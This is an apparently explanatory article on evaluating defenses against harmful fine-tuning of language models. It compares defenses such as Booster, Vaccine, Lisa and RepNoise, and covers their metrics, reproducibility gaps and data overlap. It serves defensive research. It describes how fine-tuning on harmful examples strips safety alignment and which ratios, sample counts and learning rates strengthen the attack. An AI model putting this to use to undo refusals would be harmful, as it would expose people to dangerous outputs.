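# Baseline reimplementation and reproducibility in comparisons of harmful fine-tuning defenses

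## What a defense comparison measures

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to one task. Companies such as OpenAI sell it as a service in which a customer uploads examples, the company trains its model on them, and the customer uses the trained model through the company's servers. The company has already trained the model to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety alignment. Harmful fine-tuning undoes this alignment. When some or all of the customer's examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers, the model learns to comply again, even with harmful requests that were not in the data.

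Researchers have proposed many defenses against harmful fine-tuning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) list almost forty in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey they have since updated. The usual evidence for a new defense is a table in which it scores better than several older ones, the baselines. The team proposing the new defense generally produces every number in that table. It reruns the baselines in its own pipeline, using the original code or new code, and each such rerun is a reimplementation.

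### The two-stage experiment

In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) propose a defense of the same name and test it on a small-scale version of the commercial service. They start with Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, in the version that Meta has not safety-trained. In the alignment stage, they train it on 5,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a safe answer. The pairs derive from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with both safe and unsafe answers. In the fine-tuning stage, they act as the customer and train the aligned model on a mixture of ordinary task data and harmful question-answer pairs.

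The user's data mixes harmful and benign examples. The sample number n is the total number of examples, and the harmful ratio p is the fraction that are harmful. The Booster experiments use n = 1,000 and p = 0.1 by default, which gives 100 harmful examples and 900 benign ones. The benign examples most often come from SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews that the model has to label as positive or negative.

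The attacker in this experiment chooses the fine-tuning data but has no control over how the provider trains on it, and the provider may change the training procedure at either stage. The attacker does benefit from the assumption that the provider cannot separate harmful examples from benign ones, which means nobody filters the data. With the training settings fixed, the strength of the attack depends on p and n, and both have a large effect. In the Booster paper, the undefended model gives harmful answers to 1.3% of test prompts when p is zero, 33.7% when p = 0.1 and 61.7% when p = 0.2. With p held at 0.1, raising n from 500 to 2,500 increases the rate from 13.6% to 75.3%. The larger n adds more harmful examples (250 instead of 50) and, because the number of passes over the data stays the same, results in five times as many training steps.

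### Harmful score and fine-tune accuracy

After the second stage the experimenters test the model twice. For the harmful score (HS) they give it harmful prompts that appeared in neither stage and let a classifier judge each answer:

HS = 100 × (answers that the classifier marks as harmful) / (harmful test prompts)

A lower harmful score is better. Huang and colleagues measure it with 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails test set and the dataset's moderation model, so one percentage point is ten answers. Fine-tune accuracy (FA) is the percentage of correct answers on the user's benign task, and higher is better. For SST2, they check 872 sentences and count an answer as correct if it matches the label.

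Harmful score and fine-tune accuracy (FA) need to be read together. A model that refused every request would have a perfect harmful score but be useless to the customer, while a model with no defense at all can do the customer's task perfectly well. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) found that FA hardly changes as the share of harmful data rises, so a provider who watched only task performance would not notice the attack. FA is in these tables to show how much a defense reduces task performance, and it is weak evidence of safety.

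"Harmful score" (HS) can refer to different quantities in different papers. Huang and colleagues note in their survey that some groups count answers flagged by a moderation model, as above, while others have GPT-4 grade harmfulness on a five-point scale or search the answers for particular strings. The definition can even vary within a paper. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for harmful score that averages continuous harmfulness scores, but its account of an individual experiment describes HS as the proportion of harmful outputs. One therefore has to check how each paper defines HS before comparing results.

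### The methods behind the rows

Most tables use a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline as the reference row. SFT is plain training on example prompts and answers. The baseline uses it at both stages and adds no defense, but the model still gets safety training in the alignment stage. In the Vaccine paper, when the user data contained harmful examples, the harmful score was more than 30 points lower for a model aligned with SFT than for one that skipped the alignment stage.

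Fine-tuning-stage defenses change how the provider trains on the user's data and leave the alignment stage unchanged. The provider has to apply them again for every customer. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, SafeInstr was the earliest of these defenses for language models. It mixes safety examples into the user's data, so that the model keeps training on refusals while it learns the task. Lisa alternates between training on the alignment data and on the user's data, and a penalty term keeps the weights from moving far during either phase.

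Alignment-stage defenses do their work once, before any customer arrives, and ordinary SFT follows. Four of them recur in the literature:

- Vaccine adds small worst-case disturbances to the model's hidden embeddings (the vectors that pass from layer to layer) during alignment. The model has to learn to refuse in spite of them, in the hope that it will also withstand the drift that harmful data causes later.
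- RepNoise trains the model on safe answers, pushes up its loss on harmful answers (its error in predicting them), and drives its internal representation of harmful text towards random noise.
- TAR simulates one or more steps of harmful fine-tuning during alignment and trains the model so that its loss on harmful answers is still high afterwards. A separate set of harmless questions and answers protects its general ability.
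- Booster also simulates a harmful step, but it penalizes the fall in harmful loss that the step produces. The intended result is a model on which later harmful training makes slow progress.

These methods differ in the data they need. Vaccine needs only harmful prompts with safe answers. RepNoise, TAR and Booster also need harmful answers to train against. In the Booster experiments, the 5,000 harmful examples used for this are different from the attacker's but come from the same distribution. A table that lists Vaccine beside Booster therefore compares two assumptions about what data the provider has, as well as two methods.

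### One column of the Booster table

The main table in the Booster paper gives results for different values of p on the SST2 task with Llama-2-7B. Its column for p = 0.1 and n = 1,000 is below, with the matching accuracies.

| Method | Stage of the defense | HS (lower is better) | FA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | 33.7 | 93.12 |
| RepNoise | alignment | 32.1 | 93.00 |
| Vaccine | alignment | 28.3 | 93.69 |
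| Lisa | fine-tuning | 23.7 | 92.32 |
| Booster | alignment | 8.3 | 93.23 |

The undefended model gave harmful answers to 337 of 1,000 harmful prompts. RepNoise reduced that count only to 321, so on this evidence it is barely a defense. Vaccine reduced it to 283, Lisa to 237 and Booster to 83. The highest accuracy (Vaccine) and the lowest (Lisa) differ by 1.37 points, or 12 of the 872 sentences, so none of the defenses seems to have reduced the customer's accuracy much.

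Every number in the column comes from one team. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues describe how they ran each baseline. For Vaccine and RepNoise they replaced the alignment stage and kept ordinary SFT for the user's data, and for Lisa they did the reverse. The strength of this design is that the rows share the model, the data, the test prompts and the classifier, and only the defense changes. The reader has to trust that the team ran the rival methods as well as their inventors would have. The inventors did run two of the three, since Vaccine and Lisa come from the same group at Georgia Tech as Booster. RepNoise is the only outside method in the table. SafeInstr and TAR have no rows, although the appendix compares TAR's formula with Booster's and reports that an early trial with a TAR-like loss term made training so unstable that the model repeated a single word.

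The paper's introduction summarizes such columns by saying that Booster lowers the average harmful score by up to 17.26% against Vaccine and 20.08% against RepNoise. These are differences in percentage points, averaged over five values of p from 0 to 0.2, and they hold for one task. A different method leads when the user's data comes from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. There, the same paper gives Booster a harmful score of 36.7, about the same as RepNoise's 36.5 and much worse than Lisa's 14.3.

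### Reproducibility, replication and robustness

A result can hold up in three ways, though fields use different terms for them. For these tables, a result is reproducible if the same code on the same data gives the same number. It is replicable if an independent implementation leads to the same finding, even if the exact numbers differ. It is robust if the finding still holds in a different setting, such as another model, another task or a larger share of harmful data.

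Reproducibility is the narrowest requirement, and the Booster paper allows a small check of it because some of its experiments appear to repeat others. The authors explain that setting Booster's simulated step to zero reduces it to SFT. That run has a harmful score of 31.8, while the main table reports 33.7 for SFT. Booster itself, with its default 5,000 harmful examples, scores 8.3 in the main table and 4.0 in a later experiment that varies that number. The paper does not comment on either difference.

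A larger discrepancy concerns GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The main text gives harmful scores of 3.7 for Vaccine, 5.1 for Lisa and 6.4 for Booster. The appendix gives 10.5, 10.0 and 9.5 for what should be the same setting (Llama-2-7B, p = 0.1, n = 1,000), which reverses the order. A mislabelled column is a plausible cause, since the main-text scores for SFT and RepNoise, 14.8 and 16.6, match the appendix scores for p = 0.05. But the main-text scores for Vaccine, Lisa and Booster match the appendix at neither value of p. If one team's tables can differ like this, a small gap between two teams' tables is weak evidence that either team made a mistake.

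The column provides less evidence of replication than it seems to, because replication needs a second team and the Vaccine and Lisa rows are reruns by the group that invented those methods. A different team reran RepNoise, but the setting also changed. According to the survey, the inventors of RepNoise tested it on an already aligned model and had a stronger attacker in mind, a user who holds the weights and controls the training. RepNoise's score of 32.1, against 33.7 for no defense, is therefore compatible with at least three explanations: the method may not carry over to this setting, its hyperparameters may suit this setting badly, or the reimplementation may differ from the original in some way that matters.

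A cleaner example of robustness comes from Li and colleagues, who had no part in developing Lisa. They ran it on newer and smaller models, with 200 harmful examples mixed into 2,000 samples of the SST2 task. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already safety-trained, the harmful score was 89.0 with SFT and 78.5 with Lisa. In a nearly matching case in the Booster paper, at p = 0.1 and n = 2,000, Lisa lowered the score from 74.0 to 46.7. Lisa still reduced the harmful score in the newer experiment, but by 10.5 points instead of 27.3. This comparison is also flawed. Fine-tune accuracy in the newer experiment was 53.0% with SFT and 55.4% with Lisa, while the Booster paper reports well over 90%. Because SST2 has two possible labels, accuracy this close to chance means the model had scarcely learned the customer's task, and the two experiments must differ in more than the choice of model.

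A baseline row in a new paper shows how an older method compared with others on one model, with one set of data and settings. It tests reproducibility only if the new team uses the original code and data. It counts as a replication only if the setting matches the original, and as a test of robustness only if readers can be confident that the implementation is faithful. Under changed conditions, a good score for an older method is informative, and much easier to interpret than a bad one, because a faulty rerun would seldom produce a good score by accident.

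The SFT row is easier to compare across papers than the others because it contains no defense that another team could misimplement. If two papers describe the same setup but report very different harmful scores for SFT, the difference must come from the actual setups, the scoring or chance, so differences between their other rows are suspect too.

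## The setup that papers share

Many papers on harmful fine-tuning describe nearly the same setup, adopted from earlier papers. The Booster paper describes it in full, and much of it goes back to the Vaccine and Lisa papers from the same group. Tables from different years may not be comparable despite this common setup, because some details changed and several papers inherited a flaw in the data.

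### The recipe in the Booster paper

For the alignment stage, Huang and colleagues use two sets of 5,000 examples from a version of BeaverTails that originated with RepNoise, the defense that Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Representation Noising*. All five methods in the Booster table train on the set with safe answers, and only RepNoise and Booster also use the set with harmful answers. The attacker's examples, the 1,000 test prompts and the classifier come from BeaverTails too, so the defense, the attack and the test all depend on one collection.

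Neither stage trains all seven billion weights. The experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α / r) · BA

The rank r is the smaller dimension of the two learned matrices, and their product is multiplied by α/r. Huang and colleagues set r = 32 and α = 4, so this factor is 1/8.

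Both stages use the AdamW optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and run for 20 epochs, or passes over the data, with a batch size of 10. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change, is 5 × 10⁻⁴ for alignment and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the user's data. The alignment stage therefore has 10,000 updates (5,000 / 10 × 20), and the fine-tuning stage has 2,000 when n = 1,000. The user's training is much gentler than the provider's, with a fifth of the updates at a fiftieth of the learning rate.

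AlpacaEval is an exception to this pattern. It has too little training data for n = 1,000, so Huang and colleagues use 700 examples and train for 100 epochs, or 7,000 updates. Booster did much worse on AlpacaEval than on SST2, but the attack also ran three and a half times as long, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the kind of task and how much to the longer attack.

The shared setup includes the wording of the prompts. Every example follows a fixed template with an instruction, an optional input and a response. The SST2 instruction, a one-sentence request for only the sentiment label, appears word for word in a 2026 paper from a different university.

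### Where the recipe came from and where it went

The Booster paper credits the Vaccine and Lisa papers for its two metrics and its use of LoRA. It credits its prompt templates to those two papers and to Antidote, a defense that repairs a model after the user's training. The Vaccine, *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) and Booster papers each report results on four user tasks.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues at Monash University introduce an alignment-stage defense called BECON in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026). They say they chose their three main models, Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, to allow direct comparison with earlier work. The Booster paper uses the same three. The table below compares their version of the recipe with the two older ones.

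| Item | Vaccine | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment examples | safe samples from BeaverTails | 5,000 safe and 5,000 harmful, RepNoise version of BeaverTails | 4,972, filtered from the RepNoise version |
| Source of the attack examples | BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 4,986 from a separately filtered BeaverTails file |
| LoRA | rank 8 | rank 32, α = 4 | rank 32, α = 4 |
| Alignment training | rate 1 × 10⁻³, 50 epochs | rate 5 × 10⁻⁴, 20 epochs | rate 5 × 10⁻⁴, 20 epochs |
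| Fine-tuning on SST2 | rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, 20 epochs | rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, 20 epochs | rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, 20 epochs, with warm-up |
| Batch size | 5 | 10 | 16 (10 for Gemma-2-9B) |
| Fine-tuning updates at n = 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | about 1,250 |
| Default n and p | 1,000 and 0.1 | 1,000 and 0.1 | 1,000 and 0.2 |
| Default task | SST2 | SST2 | GSM8K |
| Harmful test prompts | 500 | 1,000 | 699 |
| Judge | BeaverTails moderation model | the same | the same |

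The number of updates is not given in any of the papers and is calculated from the other rows. All three papers use n = 1,000, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 20 epochs on SST2, but the batch size grew from 5 to 10 to 16. Larger batches mean fewer updates. Because AdamW makes the size of each update largely independent of the size of the gradient, fewer updates at the same learning rate usually leave the weights closer to where they started. The warm-up in the BECON recipe, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training, weakens the attack a little more. For a given p, the attack therefore probably became milder from one paper to the next, though none of them describes it as milder.

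The results changed even more between Vaccine and Booster. Vaccine reports a harmful score of 48.6 for the SFT baseline when the user's data contains no harmful examples, while Booster reports 1.3 for what appears to be the same case. So the older recipe produced an "aligned" model that answered about half of the harmful prompts before any attack, while the newer recipe produced one that almost always refused. The alignment data is the most obvious possible cause, because the older recipe used the safe samples in BeaverTails and the newer one used the RepNoise version. But the alignment stage's rank, learning rate, number of epochs and batch size also changed, and no experiment in either paper isolates the effect of any one change.

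In the original Vaccine experiment, Vaccine's harmful score at p = 0.1 was 7.0 points below SFT's (48.2 against 55.2). Most of that gap was already present with clean user data, where Vaccine scored 6.2 points lower (42.4 against 48.6). The harmful data raised both scores by similar amounts, 5.8 points for Vaccine and 6.6 for SFT. In the Booster recipe, both methods start at 1.3, and the harmful data adds 27.0 points for Vaccine and 32.4 for SFT. The Booster experiment is the better test of resistance to harmful fine-tuning, but it is a different experiment, even though the two share n, p, the task, the base model and the judge.

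Other researchers have kept less of the recipe. In their test of Lisa, Li and colleagues kept SST2 and p = 0.1 but doubled n and switched to newer models. Rosati and colleagues, who supplied the data, never used the recipe. They attacked Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had safety-trained, with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁵. They reported the classifier's average score, between 0 and 1, instead of the percentage of harmful answers.

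The shared setup also spreads through shared authors. Tiansheng Huang is the first author of the Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and Antidote papers. He is also a co-author of Targeted Vaccine (a version of Vaccine that needs less memory), Panacea (another repair applied after fine-tuning) and CTRAP (an alignment-stage defense). Three of the four BECON authors had earlier proposed a defense called Antibody. A table with six rows can therefore reflect the habits of only two or three groups.

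### Sharing code and sharing settings

Two papers can share a setup because their experiments use the same code, or because they use different code with the same numerical settings. Only using the same code guarantees that undocumented details also match.

Huang and colleagues at Georgia Tech have made their code easy for other teams to share. The README of their Vaccine repository describes it as both a way to replicate the paper and a set of tools for evaluating defenses. The repository has one script for aligning the model and another for fine-tuning it. The fine-tuning script takes p and n as arguments, and setting them to 0.1 and 1000 gives the default attack. The repository also has matching scripts for the SFT baseline. Another team could replace the alignment script with its own method and leave everything else unchanged.

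The group publishes its other defenses in separate repositories under the same GitHub account, git-disl. It labels the Booster repository as the paper's official code but calls the Antidote repository an "unofficial re-implementation", even though the Antidote paper's first author belongs to the group. The group does not explain the label on the page. A researcher who uses that repository for an Antidote baseline is running a reimplementation, and any differences from the version that produced the published numbers would carry over into the new results.

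The papers rarely say which code they used for their baselines. Rosati and colleagues are an exception. They thank Ben Rank, who did not co-write the Vaccine paper, for the Vaccine implementation they used, so their Vaccine results come from third-party code. The Booster paper says that it follows its predecessors in metrics, prompts and LoRA, and it describes how each baseline fits into the two stages, but it does not say where its RepNoise code came from. Nguyen and colleagues describe each baseline in a few sentences without naming a source for its code. Their paper gives clear evidence that they reused settings, including the same two RepNoise hyperparameter values as the Booster paper, but it does not show whether they reused code.

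Papers also share data files. The Booster paper links to its RepNoise data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, under the same account that already hosted the Vaccine paper's checkpoints and alignment data. The group seems to distribute its own copy of a dataset that another team prepared. Anyone who follows the link gets the same examples as Huang and colleagues, including any mistakes.

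The Vaccine paper shows that results can depend heavily on a choice that the listed settings don't reveal. After alignment, the experimenter can either keep training the same LoRA matrices on the user's data or merge them into the model and start a fresh pair. Huang and colleagues tried both on SST2 and adopted the second. With one pair throughout, the harmful score was 58.2 for SFT and 55.2 for Vaccine, a gap of 3.0 points. With a fresh pair, the scores were 55.7 and 48.9, a gap of 6.8. On GSM8K, switching to a fresh pair made SFT worse by 7.0 points and Vaccine worse by only 1.0. The Booster paper gives the rank and α of its adapter but does not mention this choice. A team that rebuilt the experiment from the text could therefore match every reported setting and still halve Vaccine's advantage on SST2.

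The settings a paper states can also be wrong, or at least disagree with its results. The Vaccine paper gives p = 0.1 as its default. Its comparisons across models and across tasks are labeled "default setting", yet they report 52.8 for SFT and 42.8 for Vaccine on SST2 with Llama-2-7B, the same scores that another table in the paper reports for p = 0.05 and n = 1,000. At p = 0.1, the paper elsewhere reports 55.2 and 48.2. Someone who reran the comparison at the stated default would find Vaccine weaker than published and might suspect the reimplementation.

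Nguyen and colleagues describe a LoRA rank of 32 as consistent with the Lisa, Vaccine and Booster papers, but the Vaccine paper used a rank of 8. The error doesn't harm their experiment, though it makes the shared setup look older and more uniform than it is.

### What sharing buys and what it costs

The main benefit is that a full comparison takes little compute. The Booster paper reports alignment clock times of 0.54 hours for SFT, 1.06 for Vaccine, 1.86 for Booster and 2.69 for RepNoise. The user's fine-tuning adds 0.10 hours after any of them. Because Lisa starts from the SFT-aligned model, the five methods need only four alignment runs. If each aligned model is reused for every value of p, the paper's main table, with five methods and five values of p, takes less than nine hours of training (6.15 for alignment and 2.5 for 25 short fine-tuning runs), plus the time to generate and judge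 the answers. A small university group has the resources for that, but not for rerunning every rival method in its original setting. Those settings use different models, data and judges, so the results would not be comparable in one table anyway.

A team that is free to choose n, p, the task and the learning rate could search for a combination in which its method wins. A common setup limits this freedom, especially when the defaults come from another group's earlier paper. The protection is weaker for the group that chose the defaults, and it disappears once each paper adjusts a few settings.

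When papers share one experimental design, an error in it affects all their results, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. If each team built its own experiment, the errors would differ and partly cancel out across the literature. For example, Nguyen and colleagues use the BeaverTails moderation model as the judge and did no human evaluation of their own. They justify the choice by the model's wide use in earlier work, its low cost and its agreement with human judgments, which its developers put at 80% to 100% depending on the model tested. If the classifier systematically misjudges a certain style of answer, such as a refusal that goes on to give some of the information, a defense that produces this style will look better or worse than it should in every paper that uses the classifier.

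A shared setup also fixes what counts as an attack. Papers have kept the Vaccine paper's learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, which is lower than any rate that Rosati and colleagues used. This rate may be realistic for a service in which the provider controls training, but a defense that looks strong at this rate can fail at a slightly higher one. In a separate experiment on attackers who hold the weights, Nguyen and colleagues trained BECON on harmful data alone and found that raising the rate from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ increased its harmful score from 1.0 to 34.3. Papers that stay within the shared setup don't show how close their methods are to such a threshold.

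### The overlap in the BeaverTails splits

The clearest case of an inherited error is overlap in the data. These experiments need three separate sets of harmful prompts: one for the provider's alignment stage, one for the attacker and one for the final test. If the same prompts appear in more than one set, the harmful score partly measures memorization of those prompts, not only how the model handles harmful requests in general.

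According to Nguyen and colleagues, the RepNoise and Booster papers take both their alignment data and their attack data from one filtered subset of a BeaverTails training file, and their test prompts from a filtered subset of the corresponding test file. They observed that the alignment, attack and test data overlap, but they do not give the number of shared prompts. They add that Qi, Wei and colleagues had already pointed out the overlap in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

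This finding need not contradict the Booster paper's statement that the defense and the attacker have different harmful examples. If a dataset contains several answers to one question, two sets can have no examples in common and still share many questions. A check for repeated examples would find none, but the model would still be trained on the same question with a refusal in one stage and a harmful answer in the next.

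To repair the problem, Nguyen and colleagues took each set from a different place:

- For alignment they filtered the RepNoise dataset down to 4,972 samples.
- For the attack they used 4,986 samples that Qi and colleagues had filtered from the larger BeaverTails file of about 330,000 question-answer pairs.
- For the test they used 699 questions in 14 categories of harm, filtered from a separate evaluation set that the BeaverTails team had released.

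They describe the three sets as non-overlapping, without saying whether they compared whole examples or only the questions.

An overlap would help some defenses more than others, and its effect depends on which two sets overlap. If the alignment and attack sets share prompts, RepNoise, TAR, Booster and BECON may already have trained against the text that the attacker later uses, because they all train against harmful answers during alignment. Vaccine and SFT would gain less because they don't use harmful answers in that stage. Lisa could gain a great deal, because it returns to the alignment data throughout the user's fine-tuning and would keep training the model to refuse the same questions that the attacker is training it to answer. SafeInstr would have the same advantage if its safety examples came from the shared pool.

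If instead the alignment and test sets share prompts, every aligned model, including the SFT baseline, has seen the correct refusal to some test questions, so all scores would be too low. The methods that best preserve what the model learned in alignment, again Lisa in particular, would gain most, but the gain would come from memory of specific questions. The overlap could be large, since 5,000 alignment examples are enough to cover all 1,000 test prompts.

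Prompts shared between the attack and test sets have the opposite effect, because the model has been trained on harmful answers to some of the test questions. With p = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the attacker has only 100 harmful examples. If no test question repeats, these can match at most 100 of the 1,000 test prompts, so their direct effect is at most ten points. An undefended model would probably learn more of these answers than a defended one, which would make the gap between SFT and a good defense look somewhat too wide.

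Nobody appears to have measured the effect of removing prompts shared by the attack and test data by running the same methods on the old and new splits with everything else fixed. Published scores cannot isolate this effect because the experiments differ in other ways. On SST2 with Llama-2-7B, n = 1,000 and p = 0.2, the SFT baseline has a harmful score of 61.7 in the Booster paper and 36.3 in the BECON paper. Removing shared prompts may explain some of the drop, but the BECON experiment also had fewer updates, a warm-up, a different source of attack data and different test questions, any of which could lower the score.

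Two older experiments give indirect evidence, and both suggest that exact duplicates matter little for the methods they tested. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues varied the number of harmful examples available to the defense. The harmful score was 4.0 with all 5,000 examples and 5.1 with 50. In the worst case, the attacker draws all 100 harmful examples from the same pool of 5,000, and a random selection of 50 would contain one of them on average (50 × 100 / 5,000). Booster worked almost as well when it had seen about one of the attacker's examples as when it could have seen all of them, so its low score cannot depend on having seen them. The experiment does not rule out help from the other alignment set, which contains safe answers. It did not vary that set's size, and the set's questions may overlap with those of the attack and the test.

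In the other experiment, from the RepNoise paper, Rosati and colleagues trained their defense on 5,000 randomly chosen BeaverTails samples and attacked it with 5,000 others. At the three learning rates, the average harmfulness was 0.08, 0.12 and 0.10, compared with 0.35, 0.76 and 0.74 for the undefended model. RepNoise scored about the same in their main experiment, between 0.08 and 0.13. They also held back five categories of harm, including crime, privacy and violence, and the defense still kept the score at 0.14 or lower when the attack used only the missing category. A random split can put the same question in both the defense and attack data, but holding back a category makes that less likely.

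In the same paper, RepNoise failed when Rosati and colleagues attacked with HEX-PHI, a different collection of harmful questions. They conclude that the method needs the defender's data to closely resemble the attacker's, and they doubt that real defenders will have such data. So RepNoise, at least, seems to depend heavily on the defense's training data coming from the same collection as the attacker's examples, and little on whether it includes those exact examples. The repaired splits remove the duplicates, but all three sets still come from BeaverTails.

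## When a reimplemented baseline is still the same method

RepNoise held up well in its inventors' experiments and did little better than no defense in the Booster table. To interpret that gap, a reader has to know whether both teams ran the same method. An original experiment and a rerun can differ on four levels:

- **Training objective:** the quantity that training minimizes, with all its terms, their weights and the places in the network where they apply.
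- **Pipeline:** the training around the objective, such as which weights can change, the learning rate, the number of updates and how the model passes from one stage to the next.
- **Data:** which examples the defense receives, how many, and how they relate to the attacker's examples.
- **Starting model:** the weights before the defense begins, and especially whether someone has already safety-trained them.

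A reimplementation that changes the objective is a different method, even if the results table uses the original name. Changes on the other levels are harder to judge, because a method's inventors choose many of these settings for convenience and only some of them matter. The best evidence of which settings matter is usually in the original paper's ablations, experiments that remove or alter one component at a time.

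### Vaccine: one objective, several descriptions

Vaccine trains the model to give safe answers while something disturbs its hidden embeddings. In the original paper, Huang and colleagues write this as a minimization with a maximization inside it:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; w, ε) ]

Here xᵢ is a harmful prompt, yᵢ is its safe answer, L is the loss on that answer, and w stands for the model's weights. The vector ε collects the perturbations added to the output of every layer, and ρ limits its length. The inner step searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the safe answers.

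Finding the worst disturbance exactly would be too expensive, so the method treats the loss as a linear function of ε. The solution for layer l is then

ε_l = ρ · g_l / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖

where g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. Each update takes two passes through the model, one to compute the gradients and one to train with the disturbance in place. On Llama-2-7B this raises the time per update from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds.

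A port can contain errors here that its description would not reveal. The limit ρ applies to all layers together, so giving each of the 32 layers its own limit of ρ could make the total disturbance √32, or about 5.7, times as large. The direction of the disturbance also matters. When Huang and colleagues replaced the computed disturbance with random noise, one setting gave a harmful score of 56.0 and an accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 49.0 and 93.6% for one of the gradient-based settings.

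*Targeted Vaccine* (2024) describes Vaccine in the same way, as two passes over safety alignment data. It then proposes disturbing only selected layers to save memory. This changes the objective, because the disturbance ε must be zero in the other layers. But the new version has its own name, so readers won't mistake its scores for Vaccine's.

The choice between one adapter and two is part of the pipeline. Huang and colleagues use a fresh adapter for the user's data and call this Double-LoRA. With a single adapter, training on the user's data directly changes the matrices that hold what the model learned in alignment. Antibody and BECON also describe a double-LoRA design, so they follow the original on this point.

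A reimplementation with one adapter would still minimize Vaccine's objective, but it could make the method look weaker, as it did in the original experiments on SST2 and GSM8K. On AGNEWS, a news classification task, Vaccine led SFT by 5.6 points with either version. The single-adapter version is therefore the same method in a sometimes less favorable pipeline, and readers need to know which version produced each result.

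A discrepancy over which data a baseline uses could be more serious. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, propose the Bayesian Data Scheduler, which learns a weight for each of the user's examples to reduce the influence of those that look harmful. Their appendix describes the Vaccine baseline as using a harmful dataset to perturb embeddings. Vaccine's original objective includes no harmful dataset, and its algorithm draws every batch from the alignment data. The Booster paper also describes Vaccine as using only alignment data, and lists this as a possible weakness.

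The sentence in the appendix misdescribes the published method, but the experiment wasn't necessarily wrong. The appendix describes Booster in almost the same words, and there the mention of a harmful dataset is correct, so the wording may have been reused by mistake. Hu and colleagues also list the same candidate values of ρ as the Booster paper and the same final choice, which suggests that they took over an existing Vaccine setup. Only the code behind the row could show whether the experiment followed the published method.

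If the code did use harmful answers to compute the disturbance, the row would show results for a different method, one that uses more information about the attack and might well perform better than Vaccine. The error would also affect the paper's argument, because Hu and colleagues present their defense as an improvement on methods that need a harmful dataset to simulate attacks, and Vaccine doesn't need one.

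### RepNoise: three terms and some essential details

Rosati and colleagues give the RepNoise loss as

L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless examples and preserves the model's abilities. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, with a minus sign so that training increases it. The noise term measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise. The distribution of those activations is unknown, so the implementation compares samples of them with samples of noise, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy.

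The RepNoise paper argues that raising the harmful loss is not enough, because the model may keep the harmful information in its earlier layers and recover it quickly. Its ablation supports this. Without the noise term, RepNoise still resisted the weakest of three attacks, with a harmfulness score of 0.08, but its score rose to 0.71 under the strongest. Without the ascent term, which raises the harmful loss, it scored between 0.74 and 0.77 under all three, no better than an undefended model.

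An implementation with only these three terms would still miss essential parts of the method. RepNoise computes the ascent term at every layer by attaching the model's output head to each layer's activations. It also pairs each harmful answer with a safe answer to the same question and masks the words that the two examples share. Without this masking, training would damage the model's handling of the question as well as the harmful answer.

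When Rosati and colleagues removed both the mask and the layer-by-layer ascent, the scores after six attacks ranged from 0.36 to 0.78, compared with 0.47 to 0.74 for the undefended model and 0.08 to 0.13 for the full method. A reimplementation that followed the equation but left out these two details could therefore score very close to SFT.

The pseudocode in the original RepNoise paper swaps the α and β of the paper's equation, so that α multiplies the ascent term and β the noise term. With the paper's values of 1 and 0.001, the relative weight of the two terms differs by a factor of a million between the two versions. The equation is probably the correct one, because a later passage in the paper associates a small β with less emphasis on raising the harmful loss. Huang and colleagues report the same two values for their RepNoise baseline but don't give the formula, so the matching values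 alone don't show that they used the same objective.

### Original and ported results for RepNoise

The two sets of RepNoise results come from experiments with different pipelines, data, starting models and attacks. The training objective may also differ, but the Booster paper does not write out the loss it used for this baseline.

| | Original experiment | Booster pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B-chat, already safety-trained | Llama-2-7B, not safety-trained |
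| Data for the defense | 10,000 harmful questions, each with a harmful and a safe answer | 5,000 safe examples and another 5,000 harmful ones |
| Overlap with the attack | the attacker's own examples | different examples from the same distribution |
| Weights trained | the model's own | a LoRA adapter |
| Defense training | 1 epoch, batch size 8, rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 epochs, batch size 10, rate 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
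| Attack data | 1,000 or 10,000 examples, all harmful | 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful |
| Attack training | 1 epoch, rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 epochs, rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Score without defense | 0.47 to 0.74 | 33.7% |
| Score with RepNoise | 0.08 to 0.13 | 32.1% |

RepNoise removed more than 80% of the harmfulness in the original experiment and about 5% in the port. The different scoring scales can't explain this gap, because each result is measured against that experiment's own undefended model.

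The ported RepNoise performed poorly in more than one cell of the table. With Gemma-2-9B, Huang and colleagues measured 63.6 for RepNoise and 64.3 for SFT, which applies no defense. With Qwen2-7B, RepNoise did worse than SFT, at 33.9 against 25.5. Their RepNoise evidently did more than SFT, because its alignment stage took five times as long and needed 72 GB of GPU memory instead of 49.

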